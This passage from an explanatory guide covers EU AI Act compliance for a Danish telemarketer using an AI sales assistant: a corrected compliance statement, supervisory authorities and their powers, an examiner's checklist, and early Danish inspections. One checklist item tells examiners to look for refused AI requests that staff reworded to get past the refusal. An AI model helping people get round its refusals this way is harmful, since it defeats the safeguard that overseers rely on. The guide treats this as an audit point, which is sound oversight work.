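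The first sentence covers every duty in the Act and has no date. The second presents the vendor's result for a model as if it described the firm's product. Employees had no protection from emotion recognition until the firm disconnected their audio on 14 October. The 98% figure was equally true before and after that date.

A version that the file can support is longer:

> From 1 to 30 November 2026 we used [product and release] to open sales calls and to rank our sales agents. We checked both uses against the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, following the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines, and found no prohibited practice in that period. Until 14 October 2026 the product used our agents' voices to label how engaged they were. We have switched this function off and are taking legal advice about the earlier use. In 300 test calls with customers who seemed confused, the assistant did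 not use fear or false statements to sell. The true failure rate could still be up to about 1%, so we review calls every month. This statement does not cover other laws, or tools that staff use without our permission. We will check it again after any change to the product, and in any case by 1 March 2027.

A lawyer may well advise against publishing the sentences about the engagement labels. The firm could leave them out of a public version if it kept the dates and didn't suggest that it had always complied. The sentences should stay in the internal file, because a manager who reads only the public version might assume there is nothing to resolve.

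### Which authority examines whom

The AI Office supervises vendors whose group also made the general-purpose model, though the European Union's July 2026 amendment makes exceptions, such as for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. Buying from such a vendor doesn't put a deployer under the AI Office:

| Situation | The vendor answers to | The telemarketer answers to |
|---|---|---|
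| The vendor builds on another company's model | A national authority | Danish authorities |
| The vendor's group made both the model and the product | The AI Office | Danish authorities |
| The telemarketer belongs to that group too | The AI Office | The AI Office |

In the second situation, the Danish authority can examine how the telemarketer uses the product but can't take action against the vendor. It can send the AI Office a request naming the company, the facts, the provisions at issue and its reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Danish authority may therefore have to judge the telemarketer's use before anyone has examined the vendor, which makes the telemarketer's own tests more important.

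Denmark also divides supervision of the bans between authorities. According to the Danish act on Retsinformation, the official legal database, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, scraping of facial images and emotion recognition. Datatilsynet supervises those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The telemarketer's main risks all fall under Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, but if the speech component had inferred agents' ethnicity, Datatilsynet would have supervised that part.

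For other parts of the AI Act, supervision in Denmark started late. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) opened consultation on a draft law that covered prohibited practices and high-risk systems and was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Four days after that date, B.T.'s newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) said that Denmark still had no national supervisor for the rules that had just begun to apply. Companies had to comply with the new rules even without a supervisor.

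### What an examiner can demand

The powers of the AI Office are set out in most detail. Under the European Union's amendment, it can do the following:

- Ask for information. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete answer can lead to a fine too.
- Order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it.
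- Order a company to keep data and documents.
- Enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It needs a court's permission where national law requires this.
- Appoint outside experts and auditors.

If a company doesn't cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Before it finds a breach, the AI Office has to send the company its preliminary findings. If the company offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information.

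National authorities have general powers to request information and inspect premises under an older regulation on market surveillance (Regulation (EU) 2019/1020), and national law sets the details. In Denmark, according to Retsinformation, an authority can temporarily ban the supply or marketing of an AI system that may pose a risk, for as long as it needs to investigate. Such a ban could keep the telemarketer from getting new licences while the vendor is under investigation. A 2024 draft of the Danish legislation, held by the parliament, Folketinget, would also have let inspectors enter business premises without a court order, examine technology on site, and get help from outside experts and the police. The final law may differ.

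Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through the market surveillance authority. They also keep any existing powers to request documents directly from a company. A file the telemarketer prepared for Digitaliseringsstyrelsen could therefore reach a body examining whether the ranking disadvantages agents who speak Danish with an accent.

#### Checking the file against the product

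An examiner who reads only the telemarketer's file could miss the same things as someone who reads only the vendor's. It would be better to pick one agent and one customer and follow what happened to them:

1. Ask a team leader to open the agent's page on the dashboard, and compare every label on it with the component map.
2. Ask who has seen the agent's rank and what they decided.
3. Listen to the customer's call, and compare it with the standing instructions that applied on that day.
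4. Ask for the failed test runs. If the firm has none, find out whether its tests were hard enough.
5. Look for refused requests that someone reworded, and ask that person what they wanted.

If the team leader's screen still has a column for engagement, the examiner can stop reading about refusal rates.

### The first Danish inspections

In September 2026 Denmark announced that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) mentions telemarketing as one of the industries involved. An inspection can end with or without a finding of breach, so another telemarketer can't tell from the announcement whether common practices in its industry are lawful.

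An earlier case, though not about the AI Act, gives some idea of what the agency asks for. In October 2025 it asked the telecoms company Telenor for a written account of how Telenor filtered text messages to prevent fraud. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afslutning af tilsyn vedr. filtrering af SMS-beskeder* (2026), Telenor also had to explain how it stored the messages and what access its employees had to their content. The agency closed the case about six months later. If it asked the telemarketer similar questions about call recordings, most of the answers would be in the component map and the access records, and none would be in the vendor's test report.

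Other laws can also apply to AI at work. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reported in November that two Danish public bodies have to answer questions about their use of AI, including on data protection and employees' rights. The telemarketer could face similar questions about how it ranks agents, even if an inspector agreed that the ranking isn't social scoring.
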